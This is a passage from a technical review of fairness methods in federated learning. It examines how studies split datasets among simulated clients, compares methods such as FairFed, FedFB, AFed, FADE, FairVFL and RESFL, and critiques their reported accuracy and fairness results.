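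Federated training can also make an adversary look weaker than it should. In the lending example, averaging two fully trained copies produced an adversary that did no better than chance, despite a gap of 32 points. A rare group, slow server updates or many opt-outs can also leave D undertrained. When one group is rare, overall accuracy can be misleading, so the test should measure accuracy within each group and average the results.

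A fair test therefore freezes the encoder and trains a new attacker, preferably a stronger one. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* does this, giving the attacker increasing amounts of training. In federated learning, it is hard to find records whose group the tester knows. Li and colleagues assumed that an attacker knew the attribute for 20% of users and tested it on the rest. On the million film ratings, the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender fell from 70% to 51% with one recommendation model, but only from 71% to 63% with another.

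Whether such leakage matters depends on how people will use the model. A classifier may ignore the group information left in z. If only that classifier will make decisions, the clients can measure its gap directly by sending group totals. Testing z with a strong attacker matters more when others will train new classifiers on the representation, because those classifiers could exploit whatever the original adversary missed.

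## Simulated clients: penalties and constraints

Few researchers can train a model across real hospitals or banks, so most test their methods on a public dataset that they divide among artificial clients. This makes it easy to vary the conditions, but the results depend on the dataset, how the researchers divide it, and which of many possible trade-offs between accuracy and fairness they report.

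### Dividing a dataset among clients

The usual tool is the Dirichlet distribution, which cuts a whole into random shares. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, applied it to protected groups. For each group they drew one share per client, then gave each client that share of the group's records, picked at random. A parameter α sets how uneven the shares are. With K clients, a client's share of a group averages 1/K and has a standard deviation of

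√[ (1/K)(1 − 1/K) / (Kα + 1) ]

With five clients, the average share is 20%. The standard deviation is 33 percentage points at α = 0.1, 6 points at α = 10 and 0.25 points at α = 5,000. These are two of their example splits of the Adult census records:

| Client | Smaller group, α = 0.1 | Larger group, α = 0.1 | Smaller group, α = 10 | Larger group, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 269 | 615 | 1,505 | 3,585 |
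| 2 | 128 | 29,839 | 876 | 5,695 |
| 3 | 418 | 74 | 978 | 7,261 |
| 4 | 43 | 392 | 601 | 5,848 |
| 5 | 4,196 | 203 | 1,094 | 8,734 |

(The paper labels the groups as the sexes, but women are a third of Adult and the smaller group here is 14%, which fits a division by race.)

The data cover the same people at every value of α, so the content of the data cannot explain differences between results. With ordinary federated averaging on Adult, accuracy stayed between 83.5% and 83.7% at every α, and the equal opportunity gap stayed between 17.3 and 18.0 points. So if a fairness method does much worse at low α, the uneven split must be interfering with that method in particular.

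Changing α affects how many records each client holds as well as the mix of groups. At α = 0.1 in the example, client 2 holds 83% of all the records, so federated averaging gives its model 83% of the weight and the other four clients' models 17% combined.

This design also leaves out the conflict between local and global fairness in the lending example. Each client receives a random sample of each group, so the women at one client resemble the women at every other, and any given model has the same gap at each client as it has overall, apart from chance. A low α does test what happens when a client has few people from one group. Client 2 has only 128 people from the smaller group. If 15% of them are high earners, its estimate of that group's true positive rate uses only about 19 people.

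*FAIR-FATE* (2022) draws separate client shares for each combination of group and outcome. In one of its examples, one client has about 40% of the white defendants who did not reoffend and another has about 10%. The groups' base rates then differ between clients, so local and global demographic parity gaps can differ too. Local and global equal opportunity gaps still match, because people with the same group and outcome are still assigned to clients at random. The same α of 0.5 therefore has a different effect in the two papers. Its effect also depends on the number of clients. The spread of shares, relative to the average share, is about 30% larger with 50 clients than with five.

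Other researchers divide the data evenly or by hand. *Training Fair Models in Federated Learning without Data Privacy Infringement* (2021), another version of the FedFair paper, spreads 40,000 Adult records uniformly over 50 clients. This tests how a method performs with 800 records per client, but not how it performs when the clients' data differ. Zeng and colleagues divide COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, into two clients by age. Splitting on a feature like age can create a conflict between local and global fairness, but it tests only one degree of difference between clients.

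A random split does not reproduce the reasons real clients differ. For example, two hospitals may record a symptom differently, use different criteria for a diagnosis or attract patients with different illnesses. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) criticises researchers for building synthetic clients around data heterogeneity alone and for testing on data unrelated to the uses they cite as motivation. It finds that only a small fraction of papers used data from real federated settings or realistic data from separate organisations.

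### The trouble with Adult

Salazar and colleagues found that 33 of the 48 works on group fairness they reviewed used the Adult dataset. A quarter used COMPAS, which covers only 7,214 people. Most works considered a single attribute with two values, and none examined intersectional groups such as Black women.

Adult's records come from 1994, and its $50,000 income threshold is unusual. *Retiring Adult* (2021) points out that the median US income that year was $26,000. The threshold was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women, which is why models tend to be more accurate for these two groups on Adult. On other data, models more often perform worse for disadvantaged groups, so results on Adult may not carry over.

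*Retiring Adult* rebuilt the Adult dataset with exact incomes and tested fairness methods at thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000. *FETA* (2022), a paper on training fair neural networks, uses $30,000 because those tests showed the most severe unfairness near that level. The usual $50,000 threshold may therefore be an easier test than $30,000.

Image datasets offer more records, but some contain no people. *When the Server Steps In* (2026) includes tests on handwritten digits in which the "protected attribute" is whether the digit is odd or even. Each of the ten clients holds images of only one digit, and therefore only one "group". The correct label also determines the group, whereas it would not determine a person's sex or race.

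Researchers still use the Adult dataset. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026) divides it among ten clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 2 and limits the gap in average scores to 5 points.

### FairFed: reweighting the clients

FairFed changes only how the server averages the clients' models, adjusting the averaging weights in every round. Each client debiases its own training and can use any method to do so.

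1. Each client k measures the shared model's gap Fₖ on its own records. It also sends its contribution to the global gap F through secure aggregation.
2. The client computes Δₖ = |F − Fₖ|. If it has only one group and Fₖ does not exist, it uses the difference between its own accuracy and the overall accuracy instead.
3. Its weight changes by the rule ωₖ ← ωₖ − β(Δₖ − Δ̄), where Δ̄ is the average of Δₖ over the clients and β is a "fairness budget".
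4. The server averages the new models using these weights.

Training starts from the usual weights, and β = 0 gives ordinary federated averaging. Suppose three clients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their gaps differ from the global gap by 2, 5 and 11 points. The average difference is 6 points, so with β = 1 the weights become 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15. If the differences stayed the same, the last client's weight would reach zero after four rounds, and the published formula does not prevent it from then becoming negative.

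The rule favours clients whose gap is close to the global gap, even when the global gap is large. If the global gap is 17 points, a client with no gap loses weight. FairFed relies on local debiasing to reduce the gap, and then gives more weight to the more representative clients. In the lending example, both banks' gaps differ from the global gap by 32 points, so their weights would not change. In a Dirichlet split, where local gaps differ from the global one only by chance, the rule mainly shifts weight towards clients with enough people from both groups to measure the gap well. This probably explains much of its benefit in the tests below.

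Ezzeldin and colleagues trained logistic regression models and averaged the results over 20 runs. They combined FairFed with three local methods. Reweighting gives records fixed weights that remove the link between group and outcome. FairBatch, on which FedFB is based, adjusts the weights during training. FairRep transforms the features. Each table cell gives accuracy in per cent, then the equal opportunity gap in percentage points. A negative gap means that the disadvantaged group has the lower true positive rate. "Best local" is whichever of the three methods did best without FairFed.

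| Method | Adult, α = 0.1 | Adult, α = 5,000 | COMPAS, α = 0.1 | COMPAS, α = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.5 / −17.4 | 83.7 / −18.0 | 67.4 / −6.5 | 67.5 / −7.8 |
| Best local | 83.1 / 5.2 | 82.9 / 1.4 | 66.6 / −5.5 | 66.4 / −3.5 |
| Global reweighting | 83.4 / −3.0 | 82.9 / 1.0 | 67.3 / −6.0 | 67.5 / −7.7 |
| FedFB | 82.5 / −1.9 | 83.2 / −1.2 | 67.4 / −6.2 | 67.7 / −7.2 |
| FairFed + reweighting | 83.0 / −1.7 | 82.9 / 1.3 | 67.2 / −5.7 | 67.3 / −6.1 |
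| FairFed + FairBatch | 82.9 / −2.0 | 83.1 / −0.4 | 65.9 / −4.8 | 66.1 / −3.1 |

On Adult, local debiasing was much less effective only in the most uneven split. Its smallest gap was under 1 point at α = 0.2 and α = 0.5 but 5.2 points at α = 0.1, which was still 70% below the original gap. At α = 0.1, FairFed removed 90% of the gap and lowered accuracy by half a point, and FedFB did almost as well. With an even split (α = 5,000), most of the methods were about equal. The exception was FairFed with FairRep, which left a gap of 18.7 points, slightly more than with no fairness method.

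On COMPAS, the methods made little difference. The best result at α = 0.1, from FairFed with FairRep, still had a gap of 3.7 points and lost 1.3 points of accuracy. The paper's text gives reductions of 93% on Adult and 50% on COMPAS for a 0.3% loss of accuracy, but its table supports at most 90% and 43%, with larger losses of accuracy. COMPAS is also too small to measure differences of a point or two reliably. If each group in the test data had 250 people with a positive label, the difference between the groups' true positive rates would have a standard error of about 4 points.

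These methods targeted the equal opportunity gap and closed less of the demographic parity gap. On Adult at α = 0.1, FairFed with reweighting reduced the demographic parity gap only from 17.6 to 11.6 points.

In another test on Adult, only some clients debiased. FairFed needed 40% of clients to use reweighting before it did better than reweighting at every client without FairFed's weights. As the rule suggests, changing the averaging weights is not enough by itself. When more than 60% of clients used reweighting, FairFed also beat global reweighting, which computes each record's weight from the totals for all clients. It still improved on local debiasing when the remaining clients used FairBatch instead of doing nothing.

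Ezzeldin and colleagues also gave two clients only women and three clients only men, and split the outcomes unevenly with α = 0.5. Local reweighting had no effect because no client had two groups to compare. Global reweighting reduced the equal opportunity gap by 15%. FairFed, which had to rely on differences in accuracy in this test, reduced it by 27%.

### Trade-off curves

As the weight of a fairness penalty rises, the fairness gap usually shrinks and accuracy falls. Plotting accuracy against the gap for each weight gives a trade-off curve, and a single reported result is one point on it. One method is better than another if it is more accurate at the same gap, so two results at different gaps are not enough to rank the methods.

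A smaller gap doesn't require a fairness method. Suppose an ordinary model is 82.9% accurate on Adult and has a demographic parity gap of 15.3 points. Replacing its predictions with "low income" for a random half of the people halves the gap. "Low income" is correct about 76% of the time, so accuracy falls only to about 79.5%. On a plot of accuracy against the gap, changing the share of replaced predictions traces a straight line between the ordinary model and one that always predicts "low income". A fairness method is useful only if its results lie above this line.

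The table applies this test to Zeng and colleagues' comparison of FedFB with local and pooled training. The gap is again the largest difference between a group's positive rate and the overall rate. "Random line" is the approximate accuracy of reaching the same gap at random. For COMPAS, it assumes that the constant answer is right 55% of the time. Accuracies are in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

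| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gap | Adult random line | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap | COMPAS random line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.9 | 15.3 | – | 65.5 | 16.7 | – |
| Local debiasing, ensemble | 82.5 | 3.4 | 78 | 62.0 | 8.8 | 60 |
| Local debiasing, FedAvg | 80.1 | 12.3 | 82 | 59.5 | 5.9 | 59 |
| FedFB | 80.4 | 2.8 | 77 | 60.6 | 8.6 | 60 |
| Pooled fair training | 81.4 | 1.0 | 77 | 61.6 | 3.6 | 57 |

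On Adult, local debiasing with federated averaging did worse than ignoring the ordinary model at random for a fifth of the people. FedFB and the ensemble of locally debiased models were both well above the random line. The ensemble was two points more accurate than FedFB, and its gap was only 0.6 points larger, which is well within the spread between runs. On COMPAS, FedFB barely improved on the random line, and local debiasing with federated averaging had a smaller gap than FedFB. Pooled training was clearly above the line on both datasets.

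On a third dataset, about a bank's marketing calls, FedFB and pooled training both had a gap of exactly zero and an accuracy of 88.3%, with no variation between runs. About 88.3% of the customers declined the bank's offer, so both models probably predicted "no" for everyone, which would by itself produce a gap of zero. Ordinary federated averaging had an accuracy of 89.8% and a gap of 2.6 points, so there was little unfairness to correct.

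FedFB's clearest result comes from synthetic data, where ordinary training had a gap of 40.6 points and the two local methods left gaps of 24.8 and 30.5. FedFB reduced the gap to 5.1 points with an accuracy of 72.5%, close to pooled training, which had a gap of 2.8 points and an accuracy of 72.6%. FedFB also doesn't seem to depend on clients being alike. When Zeng and colleagues varied how unevenly they divided these data, its gap was 5.8 points in the most even split and 1.3 in the most uneven, although its accuracy was 2 to 6 points below pooled training in both.

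FairFed and FedFB each did better than the other in tests run by their own designers. In the FairFed paper's most uneven split of Adult, the two methods differed by only 0.2 points in the gap and half a point in accuracy. Zeng and colleagues found that FedFB had the better trade-off on Adult and synthetic data when both methods trained logistic regression. FedFB's gap of 1.9 points in the FairFed paper can't meaningfully be compared with its 2.8 points in the table above, because the measure, the model and the split are all different.

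### Capping each group's loss

Hu and colleagues tested bounded group loss, which caps each group's average loss, and compared whole curves of error rate against the worst-off group's loss. They divided COMPAS among 10 clients and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, among 472, with sex as the protected attribute in both. They trained models either with the cap applied to all clients' data together or with a separate cap at each client. On both datasets, the worst-off group had a lower loss with the global cap than with local caps at the same error rate. This comparison matters most for local debiasing, but it has no baseline trained on pooled data, so it doesn't show how much federated training lost.

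The global cap also gave higher accuracy than ordinary federated averaging, with a lower loss for the worst-off group, but some of this improvement may come from how the results were selected. Hu and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings on COMPAS (eight limits on the multipliers and five caps) and 56 on CelebA, and plotted only those with the best results on the test data. Ordinary federated averaging has neither setting, so it had far fewer chances of a lucky result. The same problem affects their comparison with FedFB, FedFair and FCFL, in which their method did about as well or better on demographic parity and equal opportunity, although it targets neither.

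Ezzeldin and colleagues also reported the settings that gave the gap closest to zero. A better procedure would be to choose the settings on separate validation data, then measure accuracy and the gap once on the test data.

### Supplying the missing group

Kanaparthy, Padala and colleagues (2021) prove in *F3* that a local penalty is undefined when a client has only one group, because the formula divides by the number of people in the missing group. They tested an alternative on face photographs with 50 clients, each of which had about 1,000 pictures from only one age group, either people up to age 30 or people over 30. The clients trained for accuracy alone. The method requires the server to have a small set of pictures from both age groups. The server measured each client's model on this set and averaged only the models that did best. This reduced unfairness by 25% to 82% compared with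 ordinary averaging, but accuracy fell by 0.4% to 17%.

*AFed* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each client artificial data from the group it lacks, in the form of internal representations rather than full records.

The clients first help to train a generator, a network that turns random noise and a requested group into a plausible representation of someone from that group. In the AFed-G version, each client trains a small classifier to recognise the group from the representation, and the server trains the generator until all the clients' classifiers recognise the requested group in its output. This generator tends to produce only obvious examples, far from the boundary between the groups. In the AFed-GAN version, each client trains the generator against a discriminator that learns to distinguish real representations from artificial ones, and the server averages the clients'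 copies. In both versions, the encoder learns to keep information about the group, whereas adversarial debiasing trains it to remove that information.

Each client then pairs a real representation z_r with an artificial one z_a from the other group. It mixes them as

z̄ = t·z_r + (1 − t)·z_a

where t is a random number between 0 and 1, and adds this penalty to its loss:

λ · E[ ∇f(z̄) · (z_r − z_a) ]

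The penalty measures how the prediction f changes as the input moves from the artificial person to the real one. The sum of these changes over all values of t equals the difference between the groups' average scores. If the prediction stays constant along the way, that difference is zero.

With a perfect generator, bank 1 in the lending example would compare the men in its own records, 60% of whom it approves, with artificial women who represent both banks and have an approval rate of 24%. This comparison would reveal a gap that does not appear in the bank's records. If the generator were poor, the bank would correct a gap between its real customers and artificial ones who do not represent the two banks' customers. Chen and colleagues assume that the artificial records follow the overall distribution of the clients' data when they argue that these records improve global fairness.

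In each experiment, Chen and colleagues split either Adult or one of three sets of face photographs among five clients. They used a Dirichlet distribution to set how many records each client had, then increased the imbalance. For CelebA, they gave each client pictures of different celebrities. They varied λ to draw a curve for each method and averaged five runs. The baselines included FairFed, FedFB, FedGFT, pooled training and FedReg, in which each client adds a fairness penalty on its own data.

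Both versions of AFed had a better trade-off than the baselines overall, but Chen and colleagues plot the improvement over the purely local penalty without stating its size. AFed-GAN did better than AFed-G on the photographs and about the same on Adult. On one set of face photographs, pooled training and FairFed cut the gap by two thirds, but pooled training lost more than 10% of accuracy and FairFed lost more than 20%.

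AFed-GAN also beat pooled training on the photographs by a wide margin, which is surprising because pooled training had real records from every group and didn't need artificial ones. AFed was also more accurate than ordinary federated averaging. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the generator spreading information about the overall data, but that cannot explain why AFed-GAN beat a model trained on all of that data. The additional classifier or differences in tuning may account for part of the gain. When Chen and colleagues removed the classifier on one dataset, AFed did worse but still beat the baselines. Isolating the benefit of supplying a missing group would require adding the same classifier and artificial records to pooled training.

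When only one of the five clients took part in each round, AFed-G brought little improvement, while AFed-GAN did nearly as well as it did with four.

### Reruns by other researchers

Tests of a method by researchers who did not design it are more informative, though those researchers usually have a rival method to promote. *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework* (2025) retested FairFed on COMPAS at α = 0.5, 5 and 500. FairFed's improvements were smaller and less consistent across clients than those of the paper's own method, in which each client adjusts the finished model's predictions. The paper suggests that FairFed is sensitive to experimental conditions. FairFed's gains on COMPAS were already small in the original tests, though, so this isn't quite a failed replication.

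Adjusting predictions cut the average local equal opportunity gap by about 79% at α = 0.5 and 85% at α = 500, compared with ordinary federated averaging. It took almost no extra time but reduced accuracy more than FairFed did. The measure averages local gaps, so it favours a method that works at each client separately. The paper calls α = 0.5 "extreme" heterogeneity, although FairFed's advantage over local debiasing on Adult appeared mainly at α = 0.1.

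The number of clients also affects results. *pFedFair* (2025) gives every client a fixed 20:80 or 80:20 mix of the two groups, rather than drawing the mix at random from a Dirichlet distribution. When Adult was split among 50 clients instead of 20, its method lost 1.4 to 1.6 points of accuracy in all four reported comparisons, and the demographic parity gap grew by 0.1 to 1.5 points. These changes are as large as many of the differences between methods in other papers, so a result from five clients may not hold for 50.

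*Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023), a survey and benchmark of federated methods in general, found that many papers leave out the experimental set-up, so others can't repeat their tests or compare the methods fairly. It also found that they rarely report running time or memory use.

Some newer methods learn the entire trade-off curve at once. *Learning Heterogeneous Performance-Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2025) compares its own such method with PraFFL, which can produce a model for any balance of accuracy and fairness a client prefers, without retraining. With these methods, researchers can compare accuracy at any chosen gap instead of picking a single point to report.

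## Simulated clients: adversarial debiasing

Experiments with penalties usually report the gap between groups. Most experiments with federated adversaries instead report how well an attacker can recover the protected attribute from the model's internal representation, as Li and colleagues did for gender in film recommendation. The attacker is usually a new network that researchers train after the model is finished.

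The success of the best possible attacker limits the demographic parity gap. Attackers are commonly scored by AUC, the probability that the attacker ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. As Madras and colleagues' argument showed, any classifier can serve as an attacker, and one with a demographic parity gap of g has an AUC of (1 + g)/2. So if the best possible attacker has an AUC of A, no classifier that uses only the representation can have a gap above 2A − 1. A similar link holds when the attacker sees only the model's graded predictions. On pooled data, *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy* (2022) proves that successful adversarial debiasing leaves such an attacker no better than guessing. In its experiments, the demographic parity gap also shrank.

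Real attackers perform worse than the best possible attacker, and a classifier may not use the information they recover, so attack success is no substitute for measuring the fairness gap. Several of the studies below don't measure that gap.

### A private encoder on each device

*Think Locally, Act Globally* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposes LG-FedAvg, an algorithm in which each device keeps its own encoder and adversary. Each device trains its encoder to lower the prediction loss and raise its adversary's loss. The devices share only the last part of the model, which turns a representation into a prediction, and the server averages it.

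Liang and colleagues tested this on the Adult census records, with race and sex as the protected attributes. The table gives averages over ten runs, as percentages.

| Method | Accuracy, even split | Adversary's AUC, even split | Accuracy, uneven split | Adversary's AUC, uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.7 ± 3.1 | 65.5 ± 1.6 | 83.7 ± 1.8 | 64.1 ± 2.1 |
| LG-FedAvg, no debiasing | 84.3 ± 2.4 | 63.3 ± 3.7 | 81.1 ± 1.6 | 62.7 ± 2.5 |
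| LG-FedAvg with debiasing | 82.1 ± 1.0 | 50.1 ± 1.3 | 80.1 ± 2.0 | 49.8 ± 2.2 |

In both splits, the adversary performed at chance by the end of training, as did a new classifier trained on the finished representations. Debiasing lowered accuracy by about two points in the even split and one point in the uneven split. The uneven split's larger accuracy loss relative to FedAvg came mostly from giving each device a private encoder.

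Liang and colleagues did not report the gap between groups. An AUC of 65.5% is compatible with any demographic parity gap up to 31 points, so it is unclear how unfair the original model was. An AUC of 50.1% would imply that the gap was close to zero if the attacker were ideal and had records from all devices.

Like all local debiasing, private adversaries can also fail to detect a large global gap, because they can all perform at chance when devices hold different mixes of groups. When a record comes from an unknown device, such as a new user's, LG-FedAvg combines the results of all the private models, but an encoder that hides sex in its own device's records may not hide it in another device's.

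The experiment also leaves out the most obvious alternative, a shared encoder trained against a shared adversary. Liang and colleagues considered this impossible because passing a device's data through the global model could violate privacy. But a device can run its own copy of a shared encoder without sending any records, as FADE does.

### Clients with one group each

Hong and colleagues tested FADE on the Adult dataset in a setting where private adversaries would be useless, because no client had both sexes. One client held all the women's records, and one, two, four or eight other clients shared the men's. In each of 8,000 rounds, two randomly chosen clients trained on a single batch of 64 records.

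The women's influence on the model shrinks as the number of male clients grows, even though the data stay the same. With one male client, both clients take part in every round, and the women's client gets a third of the weight in the average. With eight, the women's client takes part in only 22% of rounds. It gets 80% of the weight in those rounds because it has four times as many records as any male client. Its average weight over all rounds is therefore 18%.

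Hong and colleagues measured the equalised odds gap as the sum of the differences in false positive and false negative rates. Without an adversary, this gap widened as they added male clients. The squared adversarial loss, which gives more weight to a group the discriminator identifies poorly, worked better than the ordinary loss when there were many male clients, but worse when the groups were balanced. In both cases, accuracy stayed close to that of a model with no adversary.

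The right choice of loss therefore depends on how often each group takes part, information the server lacks because FADE avoids collecting group labels. The remaining gaps were also well above the 1.6 points that Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell's adversary left on pooled census data, measured the same way. Their adversary also received the true label, unlike FADE's, so federated training alone does not explain the difference.

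Hong and colleagues tested the effect of participation more directly with handwritten digits. One client had labelled digits from one collection, and the other had unlabelled digits from another. The adversary tried to identify which collection each digit came from, and training the model to hide this was meant to help the classifier work on both. Only one client trained in each round, and the unlabelled client's chance of selection varied from 5% to 95%. Near either extreme, accuracy on the unlabelled digits fell and training kept fluctuating. The squared loss reduced the damage. The results agree with their theorem that a discriminator becomes insensitive to differences between groups when one group rarely takes part.

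### Twenty-six people

In their other fairness experiment, Hong and colleagues predicted mild cognitive impairment, which can precede Alzheimer's disease, from records of older people's daily activity, such as walking speed and computer use. Each person was a client and had 39 samples on average. Sex was the protected attribute.

Without an adversary, the equalised odds gap was above 20 points. The ordinary adversarial loss failed to reduce it in most settings, but the squared loss reduced it in all of them, whether 5, 10, 20 or all 26 people took part in each round. With fewer than ten people per round, the gap was smaller even without an adversary. Hong and colleagues suggest that random selection kept either sex from dominating for long.

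This is weak evidence that the squared loss works, because the group comparison depends on only six men. If three of them are impaired and have equal numbers of samples, a different prediction for one of these three shifts the men's true positive rate by 33 points, more than the original gap. The 39 samples per person help little, since samples from the same person are likely to be similar.

From a dataset of 88 people, over 94% of them women, Hong and colleagues selected 13 with stable impairment and 13 who had received a normal diagnosis at least once, favouring men where they could. They also reported the model's F1 score on the training data. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of impaired cases the model finds. Because the people weren't sampled at random and the score comes from training data, the experiment doesn't show how the model would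 perform for new patients.

### Runs that fail completely

The clearest evidence of instability comes from a third set of FADE experiments, on recognising objects in images from different sources. One client had labelled images of every class from one source. Three others each had unlabelled images of only some classes, from another source. The adversary was trained to identify the source. The table shows percentage accuracy on the unlabelled images for the three tasks on which training sometimes failed.

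| Task | No adversary | Adversary, clients with different classes | Same, but the adversary also sees the predicted class | Adversary, clients with the same classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera photos to Amazon product images | 59.6 | 43.1 ± 33 | 65.9 ± 9.3 | 66.3 ± 0.3 |
| Real-world images to art | 67.0 | 46.4 ± 37 | 70.3 ± 1.6 | 67.3 ± 0.9 |
| Real-world images to clip art | 46.5 | 34.9 ± 27 | 54.9 ± 4.6 | 51.3 ± 0.4 |
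| Average of all nine tasks | 72.2 | 70.3 | 80.7 | 76.2 |

With a standard deviation of 33, the average of 43.1% is not typical of any run. If Hong and colleagues ran each task three times, as they did with the digits, the figures would fit two runs at about 62% and one at about 5%, close to the 3% expected from guessing among the 31 classes. The results for the other two tasks also fit two good runs and one that collapsed.

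The adversary improved accuracy on the other six tasks, but the failures pulled the overall average below that of a model with no adversary. The failures disappeared when the three clients had the same classes. Giving the adversary the predicted class as an input also prevented complete collapse, which supports Hong and colleagues' explanation that the encoder otherwise treats differences between classes as differences between sources.

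Collapse is less likely in most fairness experiments, where every client has labels. But it would be easy to miss, because a failed run that gives everyone the same answer lowers the average gap. Researchers should report accuracy and fairness for each run, or at least the spread of both.

### Features on different platforms

*FairVFL* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) presents an adversary for vertical federated learning, where one platform may know a person's sex while others know, for example, what the person reads and searches for.

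1. Each platform with ordinary features encodes them and sends the resulting representation to a server.
2. The server combines these into a unified representation of 400 numbers. It sends this, with some noise for privacy, to the platform that holds the labels and makes the prediction.
3. The server also converts the unified representation into a shorter "protected" one, with 32 numbers for sex or 64 for age, and sends it to the platform that holds that attribute.
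4. That platform's adversary predicts the attribute from the protected representation, and the platform returns the gradient.
5. The server reverses the gradient and uses it to remove the attribute from the unified representation. It then sends gradients to the other platforms so that they can update their encoders.

This arrangement avoids the main difficulty of FADE. A single adversary for each attribute learns from all clients' records, so there are no separate copies to average, and no adversary is trained on a client with only one group. Apart from the protected representation and the noise, the adversarial game is the same as on pooled data.

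The protected representation is needed because the unified one could reveal a person's education or family situation to the platform that knows their sex. Qi and colleagues remove such details with a contrastive step. The server gives another discriminator a person's protected representation and two unified representations, one from the same person and one from somebody else who is probably of the same sex, and trains it to pick the one from the same person. The server also trains the conversion in step 3 to make this difficult, while keeping enough information for the adversary to recognise the person's sex. If a woman's protected representation contained only her sex, the discriminator could not tell which of two women it came from.

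The server has no data on anyone's sex, so it estimates who belongs to the same group. To match a person with someone else, it ranks the others in the batch by how similar their protected representations are to that person's and picks one of the top five at random.

In tests on Adult, attackers could easily infer education and family relationship from the shared representations when the contrastive step was left out, but did little better than guessing when it was included. Giving the step more weight improved privacy further but left more information about sex and age in the unified representation, because the debiasing adversary had less to learn from.

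The contrastive step protects people only from the platform that holds the attribute. The server receives all the ordinary platforms' representations, along with gradients that depend on each person's true sex. Qi and colleagues assume the server is trustworthy, and suggest adding noise to the gradients for more protection.

### What FairVFL hides and what it costs

Qi and colleagues tested FairVFL on three datasets. For Adult, they randomly divided 12 kinds of features among three platforms. For news recommendation, they used people's news clicks, searches and browsing on Microsoft's services. For CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to detect smiles, and one platform held the images while another held labels describing the person's hair. Five attackers together tried to recover the protected attribute from the unified representation, and a lower F1 score means they did worse.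 Qi and colleagues tried three models each on Adult and the news data, and the table shows one for each. All figures are percentages.

| Data | Task measure | Task score, no debiasing | Task score, FairVFL | Attackers' F1 for sex, no debiasing | Attackers' F1 for sex, FairVFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Accuracy | 81.5 | 76.7 | 79.1 | 50.3 |
| News | AUC | 64.4 | 61.4 | 70.7 | 53.3 |
| CelebA | Accuracy | 91.9 | 90.5 | 87.3 | 51.4 |

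The attackers' F1 for age also fell, from 47.5% to 15.5% on Adult and from 21.4% to 16.0% on the news data. Three earlier adversarial methods, trained on pooled data, gave similar results. With the same kind of network on Adult, for example, their accuracy was between 77.6% and 78.0%, and the attackers' F1 for sex was about 51%. Keeping the features on separate platforms therefore did little harm to accuracy or debiasing.

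Debiasing reduced performance more than the table may suggest. On Adult, accuracy fell to about what a model would get by predicting low income for everyone, although the model did not do this, since its F1 score for income stayed at about 78%. On the news data, the three-point drop in AUC was a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing. The loss was small only on CelebA.

Qi and colleagues treat hiding the attribute as fairness and report no gap between groups. They justify equating the two with earlier work showing that a prediction does not depend on an attribute if the representation contains no information about it. An F1 of about 50% for predicting sex suggests that little information remained, but the spread between runs was 5 points on Adult and 8 on CelebA, so some runs probably left more.

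The method also needs tuning for each dataset. The weight on hiding sex was 100 on Adult and 2/3 on the news data, a 150-fold difference.

### Detecting pedestrians

Most of the experiments so far use whole records or images with one person. *RESFL* applies adversarial debiasing to a detector that finds people in street scenes for self-driving cars. The protected attribute is skin tone, measured on a ten-level scale. The detector is trained on FACET, a dataset of 32,000 photographs with more than 50,000 labelled people.

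RESFL combines an adversary with a rule for weighting clients. At each client, gradient reversal trains the encoder to hide skin tone. The detector also estimates how much evidence it has for each detection, and from this the client calculates its average uncertainty for each skin tone. The client then reports

UFM = (highest group uncertainty − lowest group uncertainty) / average group uncertainty

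and the server weights its update in proportion to exp(−2 · UFM). For example, a client with a UFM of 0.2 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with 0.7. This favours clients whose detector is about equally certain for all skin tones, which is not the same as detecting all groups equally often. A term in each client's loss also penalises unequal uncertainty.

The table compares RESFL with federated averaging and with versions that use only one of the two loss terms. Detection is mean average precision, a measure of how well a model finds and locates objects. The opportunity gap is the difference between the highest and lowest detection rates across skin tones, and the relative gap is that difference divided by the highest rate. The last column shows how often an attacker identified a person's skin tone. Gaps are in percentage points and the rest are percentages.

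| Method | Detection | Opportunity gap | Relative gap | Attribute inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 63.8 | 23.6 | 21.6 | 44.3 |
| RESFL | 66.5 | 19.6 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| Uncertainty term only | 62.8 | 20.6 | 22.6 | 14.3 |
| Adversary only | 58.6 | 28.5 | 25.7 | 14.6 |

Compared with federated averaging, RESFL improved detection by almost three points and narrowed the opportunity gap by four, although the relative gap widened slightly. The adversary doesn't seem to have caused these improvements, since on its own it lowered detection by five points and widened the opportunity gap by five, while the uncertainty term alone accounted for most of the narrowing. The adversary may not have hidden skin tone either, since the attacker did worst against the version with no adversary. The best version of RESFL gives the adversary a weight of 0.01, and raising this to 0.1 widened the opportunity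 gap to 31.4 points.

Some of these figures cannot be right. The relative gap is the opportunity gap divided by the highest detection rate, which is at most 100%, so it should never be smaller than the opportunity gap. But it is smaller for FedAvg and for the version with only the adversary. The headline result, a 17% smaller opportunity gap than with FedAvg, depends on one of these figures. The ablation also lists one combination of weights twice, with opportunity gaps of 26.3 and 41.5 points. The paper describes two attribute inference attacks, one on clients' updates and one on the detector's features for each person, but does not make clear which produced the results.

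The main comparison also tests little that is specific to federated learning, because the photographs were split evenly and at random among four clients, so each had about the same mix of skin tones. Weather made a much larger difference than any of the methods did. In a driving simulator, RESFL's detection score fell from 46% in clear weather to 17% in the densest fog, and the average of its two gaps rose from 24 to 50 points.

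### Adversaries and penalties under the same split

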